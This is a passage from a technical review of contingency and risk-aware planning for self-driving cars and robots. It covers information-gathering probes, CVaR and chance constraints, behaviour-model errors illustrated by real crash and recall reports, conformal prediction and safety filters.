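where x′ is the next physical state and b′ is the belief after the next observation. The action u can affect both. An action that costs more now may therefore be worthwhile if a more accurate belief lowers later costs. At the left turn, a dual controller would edge in as long as doing so cost less than 4.2, the difference between waiting and knowing the driver's choice in advance.

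Solving this equation exactly takes too much computation for most driving problems. *Explicit* dual control therefore adds to the ordinary objective a reward for reducing uncertainty. *Implicit* dual control approximates the equation itself, so information has value only if it helps the robot make better decisions.

### Testing whether a driver is paying attention

Sadigh, Sastry and colleagues (2016), in *Information Gathering Actions over Human Internal State*, used the explicit approach to find out whether a driver was attentive or distracted. At each step, their planner maximised

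H(b_t) − H(b_t+1) + λ r_goal,

where the first two terms are the reduction in entropy, r_goal covers the robot's ordinary aims, including collision avoidance, and λ sets their weight. The researchers chose λ by experiment.

To predict drivers' reactions, they first used demonstrations in a simulator to learn what drivers care about. They then reduced the importance of avoiding collisions to represent a distracted driver. In planning, they also assumed that drivers already know the robot's next few actions, the same fault that Tang and colleagues found in conditional forecasts.

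The planner generated several ways of testing whether a driver was attentive, though nobody had programmed these in. On a motorway, the robot car nudged into the other driver's lane or braked in front of them. At a junction, it inched forward. An attentive driver would usually respond, while a distracted one might not.

Eight people aged 21 to 26 then drove in a simple simulator. In some runs they paid attention to the road, and in others they played a game on a phone. The automated car either probed them or updated its belief passively while avoiding collisions. Probing gave significantly more accurate beliefs for both attentive and distracted drivers. On average, the car estimated a 0.66 probability that attentive drivers were attentive and a 0.34 probability that distracted drivers were. These averages combine the runs with and without probing, so they do not measure the benefit of probing.

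The study measured how well the car identified the driver's state, not whether this led to better driving. Sadigh and colleagues acknowledge that balancing learning and driving remained a challenge.

Ghose and colleagues developed a similar idea for tasks in which many goals begin with the same actions. Their planner searches possible sequences of robot and human actions and steers the person towards critical decision points while trying to make progress on the task. They tested it in cooking with up to 30 possible meals and in a game of hide-and-seek, both in simulation and with real robots. It identified people's goals earlier and more accurately than several alternatives. In the cooking task, one alternative was an information-gain method based on Sadigh and colleagues' approach. The researchers report that this method took many actions that did not fit the person's real goal. Their own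 planner needs a complete list of possible goals and assumes that the person does not change goals during the task.

### Probing only when it helps

Hu, Isele and colleagues (2023), in *Active Uncertainty Reduction for Safe and Efficient Interaction Planning*, used implicit dual control. Their planner builds a scenario tree in which the robot's actions affect both how the other driver responds and what the robot learns from the response. To limit computation, it plans for learning only in the first few steps. In their motorway example, the plan has two learning steps, followed by four in which the robot uses what it has learned.

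They combined this with a *safety filter*, which overrides the planner when a collision is imminent. Sudden overrides degrade the robot's performance, so the full version of the planner also predicts when they might happen and tries to avoid them.

In the first simulation, the robot tried to overtake a driver whose attention and preferred lane were unknown. In 50 runs, the full version had no collisions and an average cost of 1.30. A version without the filter could also avoid collisions if tuned cautiously, but its cost was 1.61, so the full version's cost was 19 per cent lower. At a junction with a pedestrian, the costs were 1.25 and 1.67, a reduction of 25 per cent. Both versions used dual control, so these percentages measure the benefit of adding and anticipating the safety filter, not the benefit of probing.

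Another test compared planners with and without dual control more directly. It used 50 recorded human trajectories from Waymo's dataset, and every planner had the safety filter.

| Planner | Average cost |
|---|---|
| Implicit dual control, anticipates the filter | 1.09 |
| Implicit dual control | 1.35 |
| Explicit dual control, using Sadigh and colleagues' entropy reward | 1.57 |
| Scenario tree without dual control | 1.81 |
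| Game-based planner that infers the other driver's strategy | 1.86 |
| Most likely intent only | 1.89 |

Implicit dual control had a cost about 25 per cent lower than the scenario tree without it, a statistically significant difference (p = 0.003). The difference between implicit and explicit dual control was not significant (p = 0.12), although it had been in the first two simulations.

The recorded drivers could not react to the robot, which made probing less useful. But a lack of reaction can still be informative, because it suggests the driver will not make room. The test therefore shows some benefit from learning that a driver is unresponsive, but not whether probing works on drivers who do respond.

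Hu and colleagues also tested five planners on one-tenth-scale cars, with five trials each. A computer controlled the other car, which sometimes made way after a random delay. In one set of matched trials, the planner without dual control stayed behind the other car, while the full version inferred that the other car would yield and overtook it. The full version's balance of safety and efficiency was similar to that of a planner that received the other car's plans directly.

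Computation can grow exponentially with the number of other road users and the number of steps in which the robot plans to learn. The method also assumes the robot can observe everyone's position and past movements perfectly.

### The risk to other people

Probing can put someone else at risk for the robot's benefit. Braking in front of a driver is a good test of attention because a distracted driver may not respond, but it is dangerous for the same reason. Probing may also change the behaviour it is meant to reveal. Sadigh and colleagues note that a defensive driver might become more aggressive and people may not react positively to being probed.

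Their planner reduces the danger by including collision avoidance in its objective. In the experiment, when the driver seemed distracted, the car returned to its own lane, braked less sharply, or backed away from the junction. But collision avoidance is only one term in the objective, so a large enough reward for information could outweigh it.

Hu and colleagues' safety filter is a stronger answer because it can block a dangerous action no matter how much the robot would learn from it. It guarantees safety if the robot starts in a safe state and the filter's assumptions about how others can move are correct.

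In *A Formal gatekeeper Framework for Safe Dual Control with Active Exploration*, Naveed, Agrawal and Panagou (2025) also require the robot to verify, before it explores, that exploring will improve its mission without compromising safety. They tested this in simulations of a quadrotor drone whose physical properties were uncertain. The method would be harder to apply to people, because the robot would need reliable limits on how they might react.

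Preventing collisions also doesn't rule out lesser harms, such as startling a driver or making them brake. Hu and colleagues' planner focuses on the robot's own performance, though they suggest future versions could consider others' interests. At the left turn, edging in lowers the robot's cost by 3.2 compared with waiting. If it raised the other driver's cost by more than that, waiting would be better overall, but a planner that counted only the robot's cost would still edge in.

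## How much weight should an unlikely but dangerous future get?

Most contingency planners optimise average performance across possible futures, so a future with a probability of 2 per cent gets only 2 per cent of the weight. That may be too little if that future involves a collision, but a robot that treats every possible danger as certain can freeze because no action looks safe. The choice of weight mainly affects the trunk, the part of the plan shared by all futures, because each branch is already suited to its own future.

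### Four rules

Suppose a robot can choose between two plans, again with made-up costs. The brisk plan costs 2 with probability 0.90, 10 with probability 0.08, when the robot has to brake hard, and 100 with probability 0.02, when it collides. The cautious plan always costs 6. Planners use four main rules to compare such plans:

- **Mean cost** is the rule from the left-turn example. For the brisk plan it is 0.90 × 2 + 0.08 × 10 + 0.02 × 100 = 4.6.
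- A **chance constraint** rules out any plan whose collision probability exceeds a cap. The planner then picks the cheapest of the remaining plans.
- **Conditional value at risk (CVaR)** is the mean cost of the worst share of outcomes, such as the worst tenth. For the brisk plan, the worst tenth contains the hard braking and the collision, so its CVaR is (0.08 × 10 + 0.02 × 100) / 0.10 = 28.
- The **worst case** is the highest cost of any outcome the planner considers, however unlikely.

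| Rule | Brisk plan | Cautious plan | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean cost | 4.6 | 6 | Brisk |
| Collision probability of at most 5% | 2% | 0% | Brisk |
| Collision probability of at most 1% | 2% | 0% | Cautious |
| CVaR of the worst tenth | 28 | 6 | Cautious |
| Worst case | 100 | 6 | Cautious |

A chance constraint counts all collisions equally, whether a scraped bumper or a fatal crash. CVaR takes severity into account. *Bridging Predictive Uncertainty and Safe Action* applies it to the distance by which the robot falls short of a safe gap. Lowering the mean shortfall in the worst futures makes violations rarer and smaller, so the paper uses CVaR as a conservative substitute for a chance constraint.

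CVaR is more cautious when a smaller share of outcomes counts as "worst". For the brisk plan, it falls from 100 for the worst 2 per cent of outcomes to 4.6 for all outcomes, where it equals the mean. CVaR favours the cautious plan for any share below 65 per cent.

CVaR is also the mean cost under a deliberately pessimistic forecast. Li and colleagues write it as

CVaR = max_q Σ_k q_k p_k ξ_k, with 0 ≤ q_k ≤ 1/(1 − α) and Σ_k q_k p_k = 1,

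where p_k and ξ_k are the probability and cost of branch k, and q_k is a multiplier. For the worst tenth, α is 0.9 and no multiplier can exceed 10. The collision's probability therefore rises from 0.02 to 0.20, hard braking takes the remaining 0.80, and the mean is 0.20 × 100 + 0.80 × 10 = 28. A planner that uses this rule has some protection if its behaviour model underestimates a dangerous branch, which is one reason Chen and colleagues gave Branch MPC a CVaR version. *An Efficient Risk-aware Branch MPC for Automated Driving* (2024) shifts weight to the costlier branch in the same way, to guard against misreading another driver's intentions.

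### Dangers missing from the forecast

CVaR gives no weight to a danger that the forecast leaves out, because multiplying a probability of zero by ten still gives zero. A planner that draws 16 independent futures misses an outcome with a 2 per cent probability in about 72 per cent of planning rounds (0.98¹⁶). In about 19 per cent of rounds, the brisk plan costs 2 in all 16 sampled futures, so even the worst-case rule prefers that plan.

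A chance constraint becomes erratic with so few samples. One collision in 16 gives an estimate of 6.25 per cent, so a planner with a 5 per cent cap rejects the brisk plan if any sample contains a collision and accepts it otherwise. The true probability is 2 per cent in both cases. The planner would need 149 samples for a 95 per cent chance of seeing at least one collision.

In *RAP*, Nishimura, Mercat and colleagues (2022) made the forecaster pessimistic. During training, they estimated the CVaR of the robot's plan from many samples, then trained a second network to generate dangerous futures more often. The average cost over a few of these biased futures approximates the CVaR, so an ordinary planner that minimises mean cost can use them.

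Nishimura and colleagues tested this in a simulation in which a pedestrian crosses the robot's path either slowly or quickly. A CVaR planner with ordinary forecasts did clearly worse when it had fewer than 16 samples. They then made the pedestrians 25 per cent slower than in the training data and measured a cost based on the time to collision. With one sample, this cost was 0.46 for the CVaR planner and 0.34 for the planner with biased forecasts. With 64 samples, the figures were 0.37 and 0.34, so biasing the forecasts mainly reduced the number of samples needed. They warn that their method may be inadequate for extremely unlikely catastrophes.

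### MARC: extra weight for dangerous branches

Li and colleagues' planner, MARC, applies CVaR to a trajectory tree. It splits each branch's cost into a safety part, which covers distance to other vehicles and to the edge of the drivable area, and a remainder for progress and comfort. The CVaR multipliers apply only to the safety part, so a branch gets no extra weight just for being slow.

The planner alternates between two calculations. In one, it holds the trajectories fixed and finds the multipliers that make the total safety cost as high as the limits allow. In the other, it holds the multipliers fixed and recomputes the trunk and branches to lower the total cost. Extra weight on a dangerous branch can make the robot slow down in the trunk, before it is clear whether the danger is real.

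In the main test, a neighbouring car cut in and forced the robot to give way. Each version of the planner drove 100 runs from random starting positions.

| Version | Runs without a collision | Mean peak braking | Mean closest distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| No branches | 83 | 3.48 m/s² | 1.37 m |
| Fixed branching time | 93 | 2.52 m/s² | 2.53 m |
| Adjustable branching time | 96 | 1.63 m/s² | 3.45 m |
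| Adjustable branching time and CVaR | 100 | 1.14 m/s² | 4.12 m |

Most of the improvement came from branching. CVaR removed the last four collisions, a difference small enough to be chance, and made the braking gentler because the robot responded earlier. But the other car cut in every time, so the test could measure only the benefit of caution, not how much time the robot would lose if the other car stayed in its lane.

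Li and colleagues compared MARC with EPSILON, a planner that optimises its trajectory for a single selected scenario, and gave both the same forecasts. In one test, they added noise that made a neighbouring car seem likely to change lanes when it was not going to. MARC finished in 7.6 seconds and EPSILON in 8.7, and MARC's strongest acceleration or braking was 0.78 m/s², against 1.13 m/s² for EPSILON. The two planners differ in many ways, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of CVaR.

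More recent planners also treat danger more pessimistically than progress. *RCSP* (2026), a method for robots moving among obstacles, maximises average progress minus a multiple of the CVaR of risk. *RiSE-Drive* (2026) scores a car's candidate trajectories by the mean, CVaR and variability of their outcomes across futures. Both methods judge each candidate as a single plan for all the sampled futures, so they add caution but do not plan a separate response to each future.

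*Risk-Averse Online POMDP Planning via CVaR of the Immediate Cost* (2026) applies CVaR to each time step separately, which lets engineers keep their existing planning algorithm. However, this approach may underestimate the risk of a whole trajectory if one bad step tends to lead to another.

### RACP: a cap on probability times severity

*RACP* uses a cap instead of extra weight. For each time step k and each other vehicle, it calculates

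risk = γ^k × (collision probability) × (severity),

where γ is at most 1 and can give later steps less weight. Severity is

m_R / (m_R + m_O) × (relative speed),

where m_R is the robot's mass and m_O the other vehicle's. The planner rejects any trajectory whose highest risk exceeds the cap, which was 0.05 in the tests. The trunk must meet the cap with all modes taken into account, and each branch must meet it for its own mode. If no trajectory qualifies, the robot takes the feasible one with the lowest risk.

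Multiplying the probability of a collision by its severity lets the robot accept a higher probability of a minor collision than of a severe one. For vehicles of equal mass, a collision at a relative speed of 2 m/s has a severity of 1, and the robot can accept a 5 per cent probability of it. At 10 m/s the severity is 5, and the robot can accept only 1 per cent.

With its mass term, the formula gives the change in the *other* vehicle's speed when two vehicles collide and move off together. For a robot car of 1,500 kilograms, the mass factor is 0.95 for a person of 75 kilograms, 0.5 for an equal car and 0.09 for a lorry of 15,000 kilograms. The formula therefore rates hitting the lorry as about a tenth as severe as hitting the person at the same relative speed, although hitting the lorry would be the most dangerous of the three collisions for the robot car's passengers. The paper acknowledges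 that the measure ignores how vulnerable different road users are, and suggests adjusting it when the robot can recognise them.

Its experiments included 30 overtaking runs and 100 left turns at a junction, all in simulation.

| Planner | Speed when overtaking | Closest distance when overtaking | Speed in the left turn | Collision rates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RACP | 17.1 m/s | 0.61 m | 8.1 m/s | 0%, 0% |
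| Branch MPC | 15.3 m/s | 0.82 m | – | 0% |
| One trajectory for all modes | 14.9 m/s (never overtook) | 1.20 m | 5.9 m/s | 0%, 0% |
| Most likely mode only | 17.6 m/s | 0.48 m | 8.5 m/s | 2.7%, 3.5% |

The single-trajectory planner had the same cap and updated its beliefs in the same way, so the comparison is good evidence for branching. It doesn't show whether the risk formula works better than a plain collision probability, or whether 0.05 is the right cap, because the experiments varied neither.

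RACP had no collisions in these runs or in 100 more at a T-junction. If its true collision rate were 1 per cent, there would still be about a one in ten chance of seeing no collisions in 230 runs.

The overtaking tests also show how a cap affects driving. The cost function covered speed, position in the lane and smoothness but not safety, so the planner gained nothing by reducing risk further once it was below the 0.05 cap, and the highest risk it took was 0.0491. At the T-junction, it braked later and harder than the single-trajectory planner, with a mean peak acceleration of 2.9 m/s² against 1.2, and stopped closer to other vehicles. Under CVaR, by contrast, a planner still gains by making its worst outcomes less severe.

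### What a cap of 5 per cent means

A cap on collision risk can allow a total risk above the cap. RACP checks each vehicle and time step separately, so three vehicles that each have an independent 4 per cent chance of hitting the robot would all pass the check, although the chance of at least one collision is 11.5 per cent.

Collisions are often much rarer than the cap allows. *Chance-Constrained Trajectory Planning with Multimodal Environmental Uncertainty* (2025) tested planners with a 5 per cent cap in two junction scenes. One planner broke the safety limit in 0.045 per cent of newly sampled forecasts in one scene and 0.334 per cent in the other. These forecasts came from the same forecaster the planner had used, so the test did not cover errors in the forecaster.

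How the planner calculates the probability also matters. In *Chance-Constrained MPPI under State and Dynamic Object Prediction Uncertainty*, Serfling, Doll and Radkhah-Lens (2026) simulated a small robot in a corridor full of pedestrians. Their planner, which did not use branches, allowed for errors in the robot's estimate of its own position as well as uncertainty about people's movements. In the densest crowd, the robot reached its goal in 78 per cent of runs with this planner, compared with 50 per cent with another non-branching planner that allowed only for uncertainty about people's movements.

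### Who should choose the level of risk?

Li and colleagues let the user set the risk level, because human drivers react differently even when they expect the same behaviour from others. Passengers have reason to want a say, since they bear the delay and share the danger. A passenger who prefers a more cautious ride usually doesn't put anyone else at greater risk.

The same argument does not cover a passenger who wants a riskier ride, because pedestrians and other drivers would bear some of that risk without having agreed to it. This is the main case for public rules. In Britain, the government's consultation *Automated vehicles* (2026) invited the public to comment on the principles that will determine which self-driving vehicles may use the roads. Lewis Silkin's *UK government consults on safety principles for automated vehicles* (2026) explains that, by law, the principles must aim for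 vehicles at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers, and for safer roads overall.

International rules leave more of the decision to manufacturers. According to UN News (2026), manufacturers must show that their systems pose no "unreasonable risk" and must monitor how they perform on the road. Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) describes the approach as a "safety case", a structured argument backed by evidence, rather than a single performance threshold.

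There are two practical reasons not to write a planner's cap into law. The first is that a car making ten manoeuvres a day, each with a true collision probability of 5 per cent, would crash every other day on average. Caps of this size are usable only because the robot keeps replanning and real collisions are much rarer than the cap allows. The second is that a manufacturer could meet a legal cap by using a forecaster that underestimates danger. The weakness of a safety case is that the company making it also benefits from a faster service, so much depends on independent checks and on monitoring after the vehicles are in use.

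### Should saved time be able to outweigh harm to others?

A planner that minimises mean cost puts delay and injury on one scale. This can be justified because every trip carries some risk, so a robot that never traded any safety for time would never set off. A common scale makes that trade explicit. It also means that any reduction in risk lowers the mean cost, whereas a cap on risk alone gives the planner no incentive to go below the cap.

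The case against the mean rule is that the benefits and harms may fall on different people. In the opening example, suppose the collision cost of 100 falls entirely on a pedestrian and the other costs fall on the passenger. The mean rule chooses the brisk plan because a small saving for the passenger in 90 per cent of cases outweighs a serious injury to the pedestrian in 2 per cent. Counting harm to the pedestrian more than 1.7 times as heavily as the passenger's costs would reverse the choice, but the calculation does not determine the right multiplier.

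RACP avoids setting this exchange rate by including delay in the cost and limiting collision risk with a cap, so saving time can never justify exceeding the cap. In RACP's tests, however, any risk to the pedestrian below the cap had no weight in the cost. A planner could combine the two approaches by strictly capping serious harm to others and adding a cost for the remaining risk, though someone would still have to choose the cap and the size of that cost.

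## What happens when the behaviour model is wrong?

A contingency plan prepares the robot only for the futures in its tree, and those futures usually come from the behaviour model. The model may leave out a future, give it the wrong probability or misjudge how people will react to the robot. People may also start to behave differently because the robot does not drive like the drivers in the recordings. The left-turn example shows how much harm each error can do.

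### Four kinds of error

A *missing future* is one for which the plan has no branch. For example, suppose that 5 per cent of oncoming drivers slow down and then speed up again, but the model counts them among the 60 per cent who yield. The robot edges in, sees such a car slow down and turns into its path, at a cost of 101. The true mean cost of the plan is 0.55 × 4 + 0.05 × 101 + 0.40 × 11 = 11.65, but the planner still calculates 6.8. Waiting outside has a lower mean cost if more than about 3.3 per cent of drivers behave like this.

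*Wrong probabilities* often do less harm. If the true probability of yielding is 0.6, a contingency planner makes the right choice for any forecast between 1/7 and 89/90, because each branch suits the future it was planned for. A forecast of 0.95 is enough to make a fixed planner turn without checking, while a contingency planner makes that mistake only if the forecast is close to certain. But if a contingency planner drops unlikely branches to save time, a wrong probability can make it leave out a possible future.

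Errors in predicted reactions matter most when the trunk depends on those reactions. If only 10 per cent of drivers yield to a robot that edges in, instead of the forecast 60 per cent, the plan's cost is 10.3, only slightly worse than waiting outside, because the robot can still stop. A robot doesn't have that option once it moves into a motorway gap that is too small unless the driver behind brakes. Mustafa and colleagues attributed most of the collisions in their merging tests to this kind of prediction error.

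*Changed behaviour* can make a model wrong even if it accurately describes how people treat human drivers. Local drivers might learn, for example, that a robotaxi always stops when they keep going, and yield to it less often. *Who Moved My Distribution?* (Binny and Dixit, 2025) describes a similar feedback loop. The robot changes how it drives to allow for errors in its forecasts, the people around it respond, and their responses change the errors. The paper calls this an *endogenous distribution shift* because the robot causes it. In a single encounter, the effect on the plan is the same as that of a wrongly predicted reaction. But more recordings of human drivers will not correct the model, and each software update can start the process again.

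### Wrong forecasts on the road

Official accident and recall reports identify a wrong forecast in several crashes. They rarely explain how the planner chose its actions, so it is partly a matter of judgement whether a contingency plan would have helped.

On 18 March 2018, an Uber test car travelling at about 44 mph in Tempe, Arizona, struck and killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across the road, away from any crosswalk. The car's software never predicted that she would cross. According to the NTSB, the US agency that investigates transport accidents, the software detected her 5.6 seconds before impact but classified her at different times as a vehicle, an unknown object and a bicycle. Each time the classification changed, the software discarded her earlier positions. It treated unknown objects as stationary and generally expected vehicles and bicycles to travel along their lane. It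 could predict that a pedestrian would cross away from a crosswalk, but it never classified her as a pedestrian.

Her predicted path did not fully overlap the car's until 1.2 seconds before impact. The software then delayed braking for one second, as Uber had designed it to do because of concerns about false alarms. The human operator, whose job was to take over in an emergency, had been looking down until about a second before the crash.

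A contingency planner with the same forecasts would have done no better, because none of its branches would have contained a crossing pedestrian. A planner with such a branch would have had enough time to stop, since the car was 74 metres away 3.9 seconds before impact and steady braking at about 2.7 m/s² would have been enough. Uber later changed the software to keep an object's earlier positions when its classification changes.

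In December 2023, two Waymo cars in Phoenix hit the same pickup truck several minutes apart. A tow truck was pulling the pickup backwards and at an angle, so it stuck out into the next lane. According to Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 24E-013* (2024), which covered 444 vehicles, the software had predicted the pickup's movement incorrectly. Nobody was hurt. Adding branches to the plan would have helped only if one of them included the pickup continuing at that angle. However, the pickup would have kept departing from an incorrect forecast, giving the car a reason to trust the forecast less. The second collision shows that cars with the same software can repeat one another's mistakes.

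In March 2023, a Cruise car ran into the back of an articulated bus in San Francisco. The bus had pulled out ahead of the car, and its rear section then hid its front section. Cruise's *Equipment Recall Report* (2023) explains that the software predicted the bus would keep moving forward because it assumed the hidden front section was still doing so. The bus was slowing down, and the car braked too late. A planner can always include a branch in which the vehicle ahead brakes, whatever the forecaster predicts. That branch would have reduced the danger by making the car keep a longer gap, but it would not have corrected the software's mistake about what the bus was already doing.

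The clearest case of a wrong probability comes from Zoox's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E-029* (2025), for a recall of 270 vehicles. At speeds above 40 mph, the software could make an "inaccurately confident prediction" that a car creeping out of a driveway would enter the lane, when the car was about to stop. Claims Journal (2025) reported that in April 2025, an empty Zoox robotaxi in Las Vegas slowed and steered right because its software predicted that a car would keep moving. The car stopped instead, and the two collided.

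A contingency plan would probably have helped here. Both futures were familiar, and a planner that enforced its collision limits in every branch would have kept a safe path available for each, if one existed. A planner that only multiplied the collision penalty by a tiny probability might have made the same mistake.

It is harder to say whether a contingency plan would have helped a Cruise car that was making an unprotected left turn in June 2022. An oncoming car was approaching at about 40 mph in a 25 mph lane for buses and right turns. According to Cruise's *Equipment Recall Report* (2022), the software predicted that this car would turn right, into the Cruise car's path. A safety feature braked hard to avoid a front-end collision, and the Cruise car stopped in the junction. The other driver then went straight on and hit the Cruise car's rear side.

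A planner that also prepared for the driver to go straight on could have looked for a position that was safe in both futures, though there may not have been such a position once the car was in the junction. Cruise described a choice between two risks, but also said its updated software would have taken a path that avoided the crash. A contingency planner's best opportunity would have come earlier, when the car could still wait outside the junction. Cruise knew of only one such crash in more than 123,560 driverless unprotected left turns, so ordinary testing might not have revealed the problem.

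Waymo recalled 3,067 vehicles in December 2025 after its software misjudged the cars' effect on others. Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) traces the problem to a new method for predicting what other road users intend to do. The cars stopped for school buses, but sometimes drove on while the red lights were still flashing because the software determined that the cars were in the way. No collisions resulted, but Waymo knew of 12 citations.

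A contingency plan could have kept the car waiting until the bus moved or turned off its lights. A fixed rule to stay put while the lights are flashing is simpler, and Waymo's update prioritised staying put over getting out of the way. The update may not have been enough. NHTSA, the US road safety regulator, began examining it in November 2026 and said that most of the reported incidents happened after Waymo finished installing it, according to The Machine Record's *NHTSA opened a recall query*.

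The reports on the main case from 2026 are less specific about the cause. NHTSA's *ODI Resume* (2026) lists 16 crashes involving cars with Avride's driving system, including some in which the car changed lanes into another vehicle, and suggests "inappropriate assertiveness" as a possible problem. Avride's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E059* (2026) attributes the lane-change fault to "inaccurate lateral maneuvers with high confidence". Neither document identifies a wrong forecast as the cause, so the fault may have been in the planner.

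### Lowering confidence when people act unexpectedly

One defence is for the robot to check how well its behaviour model explains what people are doing. Fisac, Bajcsy and colleagues (2018), in *Probabilistically Safe Robot Planning with Confidence-Based Human Predictions*, used a model that gives each possible action u a value Q(u), which is higher if the action takes the person more directly to their presumed goal. The probability of the action is

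P(u) = e^(βQ(u)) / Σ_u′ e^(βQ(u′)).

Fisac and colleagues treat β as the robot's confidence in its behaviour model, although researchers usually interpret it as how rational the person is. A high β keeps the forecast close to the most direct route, and β = 0 makes every action equally likely. After each movement, the robot uses Bayes' rule to update the probabilities of about ten values of β.

Suppose β can only be 5 or 0.1, the robot gives these probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, and walking straight on has a value 1 higher than stepping aside. The robot then predicts a 5 per cent chance, approximately, that the person will step aside. If the person does so, perhaps to avoid a coffee spill that the robot has not detected, the probability of β = 5 falls from 0.9 to 0.11, and the predicted chance of another step aside rises to 42 per cent. The forecast now covers more of the floor, so the robot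 keeps further away. Older observations gradually lose weight, which allows the robot's confidence in its model to recover.

Fisac and colleagues combined these forecasts with a planner for a small quadcopter. The planner rejected any path with a collision probability above 1 per cent and allowed for the largest possible difference between the planned and actual paths. A contingency planner could use the same confidence measure to widen the forecast in every branch.

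The method assumes that the person does not react to the robot, and it can lower the robot's confidence only after the person has done something unexpected. The forecast also includes only the movements in the model. In the quadcopter example, people either stood still or walked at about 1 m/s, so even the least confident forecast did not allow for someone starting to run. The confidence update has to be very fast, so *Fast Confidence-Aware Human Prediction via Hardware-accelerated Bayesian Inference for Safe Robot Navigation* (2026) uses hardware acceleration.

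### Error bounds from held-out data

*Conformal prediction* measures a forecaster's past errors and uses them to set a safety margin. Mirzaeedodangeh, Shekhtman and colleagues (2025), in *Safe Planning in Interactive Environments via Iterative Policy Updates*, describe the usual procedure:

1. Run the forecaster on N recorded encounters that were not part of its training data.
2. For each encounter, find the largest distance between the predicted and true positions at any time.
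3. Sort these N errors and take the one at position ⌈(N + 1)(1 − α)⌉ from the smallest, where α is the acceptable failure rate and the brackets mean rounding up.
4. Plan a path that stays at least this far from the predicted positions, plus the normal safety distance.

With 99 encounters and a failure rate of 5 per cent, the margin is the 95th smallest error. If that is 0.8 metres, a new person will stay within 0.8 metres of the predicted path with at least 95 per cent probability. A failure rate of 1 per cent needs at least 99 encounters. With fewer, the position in step 3 exceeds N and the procedure gives no finite margin.

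This guarantee holds even when the forecaster is inaccurate, because poor forecasts lead to a larger margin. It mainly requires *exchangeability*, which means roughly that the new encounter comes from the same source as the recorded ones. The guarantee also applies only on average, so the margin might fail in 1 per cent of encounters on quiet streets and 20 per cent at busy crossings, and still fail in no more than 5 per cent overall.

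A single margin works badly when people may do very different things. After four seconds, a car that brakes at 2 m/s² is 16 metres behind one that keeps its speed. A margin around one predicted path would have to cover both possibilities, which could leave the robot unable to move. A contingency planner could put a smaller margin around the path in each branch, but it would need to measure the errors for all the branches together, including encounters that matched none of them.

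Interaction breaks the exchangeability requirement. Suppose engineers measure the prediction errors while a car drives slowly past pedestrians and find that a margin of 0.8 metres is enough, which is less than the planner had been using. With the smaller margin, the planner drives faster and passes closer. Pedestrians are now reacting to a car that behaves differently, so the old errors may not describe their movements. Measuring again gives a new margin, which changes the car's driving and may change the pedestrians' behaviour again.

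Mirzaeedodangeh and colleagues deal with this by changing the plan in stages. They start with a margin that they know is large enough, such as 2 metres, run the plan many times and measure the errors. For the next plan, they add an allowance for how much the change could affect people:

new margin = measured margin + L × (largest change in the robot's controls)

L is an upper limit on how much people's positions can change per unit change in the robot's controls. If the measured margin is 0.8 metres, L is 3 metres per m/s², and the robot's acceleration changes by up to 0.2 m/s², the new margin is 0.8 + 3 × 0.2 = 1.4 metres.

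Each stage needs a lot of data. To allow for chance in the measurements, Mirzaeedodangeh and colleagues replace the failure rate α with the stricter value α − √(ln(1/δ) / 2n), where n is the number of runs and δ is the chance that the measured margin is too small. With α = 5 per cent and δ = 1 per cent, the stricter value is positive only with more than 900 runs.

The assumption about L, that a small change in the robot's driving can move people only a little, is harder to satisfy. A slight slow-down can decide whether a pedestrian crosses or waits, and the two resulting positions may be metres apart. Zgonnikov and colleagues found in an experiment that such small cues affect drivers' decisions. A very large L could allow for this, but the margin might then be too wide to use.

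The robot's controls stay fixed within each encounter, so the guarantee does not yet extend to contingency plans. Mirzaeedodangeh and colleagues demonstrated the method with a car and a pedestrian and with a quadcopter. Binny and Dixit also alternate between measuring errors and adjusting the robot's controller, and they give conditions under which this process converges.

Exchangeability can fail for reasons unrelated to the robot, such as heavier traffic, poor visibility or different social norms. *When Environments Shift* (2026) applies a more robust form of conformal prediction to these cases.

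### Filters that override the plan

Zheng and colleagues describe a common type of safety filter, which checks each command just before the robot carries it out. It uses a *control barrier function*, B(x), which is zero or more in safe states and negative outside them. The filter chooses the command u closest to the planner's choice that satisfies

B(f(x, u)) ≥ (1 − γ) B(x),

where f(x, u) is the robot's next state and γ, which is greater than 0 and at most 1, limits how quickly the robot can approach the boundary.

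In the earlier crossing example, the car is 20 metres away, travelling at 10 m/s, and needs 12.5 metres to stop, so B could be the remaining 7.5 metres. With γ = 0.2, B can fall by at most a fifth of its current value at each check. If the filter checks every tenth of a second, the car can keep its speed for three steps, during which B falls to 4.5 metres. A fourth step at the same speed would reduce B to 3.5 metres, just below the limit of 3.6, so the filter makes the car brake at about 0.4 m/s². It applies harder braking later if necessary, and the car can always stop before the crossing.

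This filter does not use the probability that another driver will yield, so a wrong probability cannot affect it. But it depends on its model of the car and the road. If ice limits braking to 2 m/s², the car needs 25 metres to stop. The filter would still calculate 7.5 metres to spare, even though the car could no longer stop in time.

Some filters calculate the largest set of states from which the robot can stay safe even under the worst disturbances in their model. Zheng and colleagues report that calculating this set exactly becomes impractical with about five or more state variables. Neural networks can approximate it for more complex systems, but proving that a learned filter is safe during contingencies remains an open problem.

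An override can also cause a collision. Zoox reported two cases from April 2024 in which one of its test cars braked unnecessarily hard and a motorcycle hit it from behind. In one case, the software had wrongly predicted a collision. NHTSA later concluded that Zoox's cars had contributed to four collisions, three of which caused injuries. In the Cruise left-turn crash, the safety feature acted on the same wrong forecast as the rest of the software, so it was not an independent check.

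### Branches that end in a safe state

A branch can avoid collisions until the planner's horizon and still leave the robot unable to avoid one afterwards. For example, a four-second plan may end with a car travelling at 10 m/s only 5 metres from a blocked lane. Zheng and colleagues describe how to rule this out by requiring each branch to end in a *control-invariant set*, a set of states from which the robot always has an action that keeps it in the set. Standing still outside the junction can be one of these states.

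This condition also helps the robot find a safe plan in the next round. After carrying out the first step, it can reuse the rest of the old tree and add to the end of each branch one action that keeps it in the safe set. The argument works only if the old tree covers every future in the new forecast. If the forecaster adds a new mode, the robot may already be in a position with no safe response.

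Engineers also have to choose the safe states carefully. A stationary car may be safe at the side of the road but not in the middle of a junction. An emergency branch based on reachable sets, as in the two-branch planner described earlier, also covers intentions that the forecaster missed, if the planner's assumptions about speed and acceleration are correct. A planner that assumed everyone obeys the speed limit would not have covered the oncoming car in Cruise's left-turn crash.

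### What "guaranteed safe" covers

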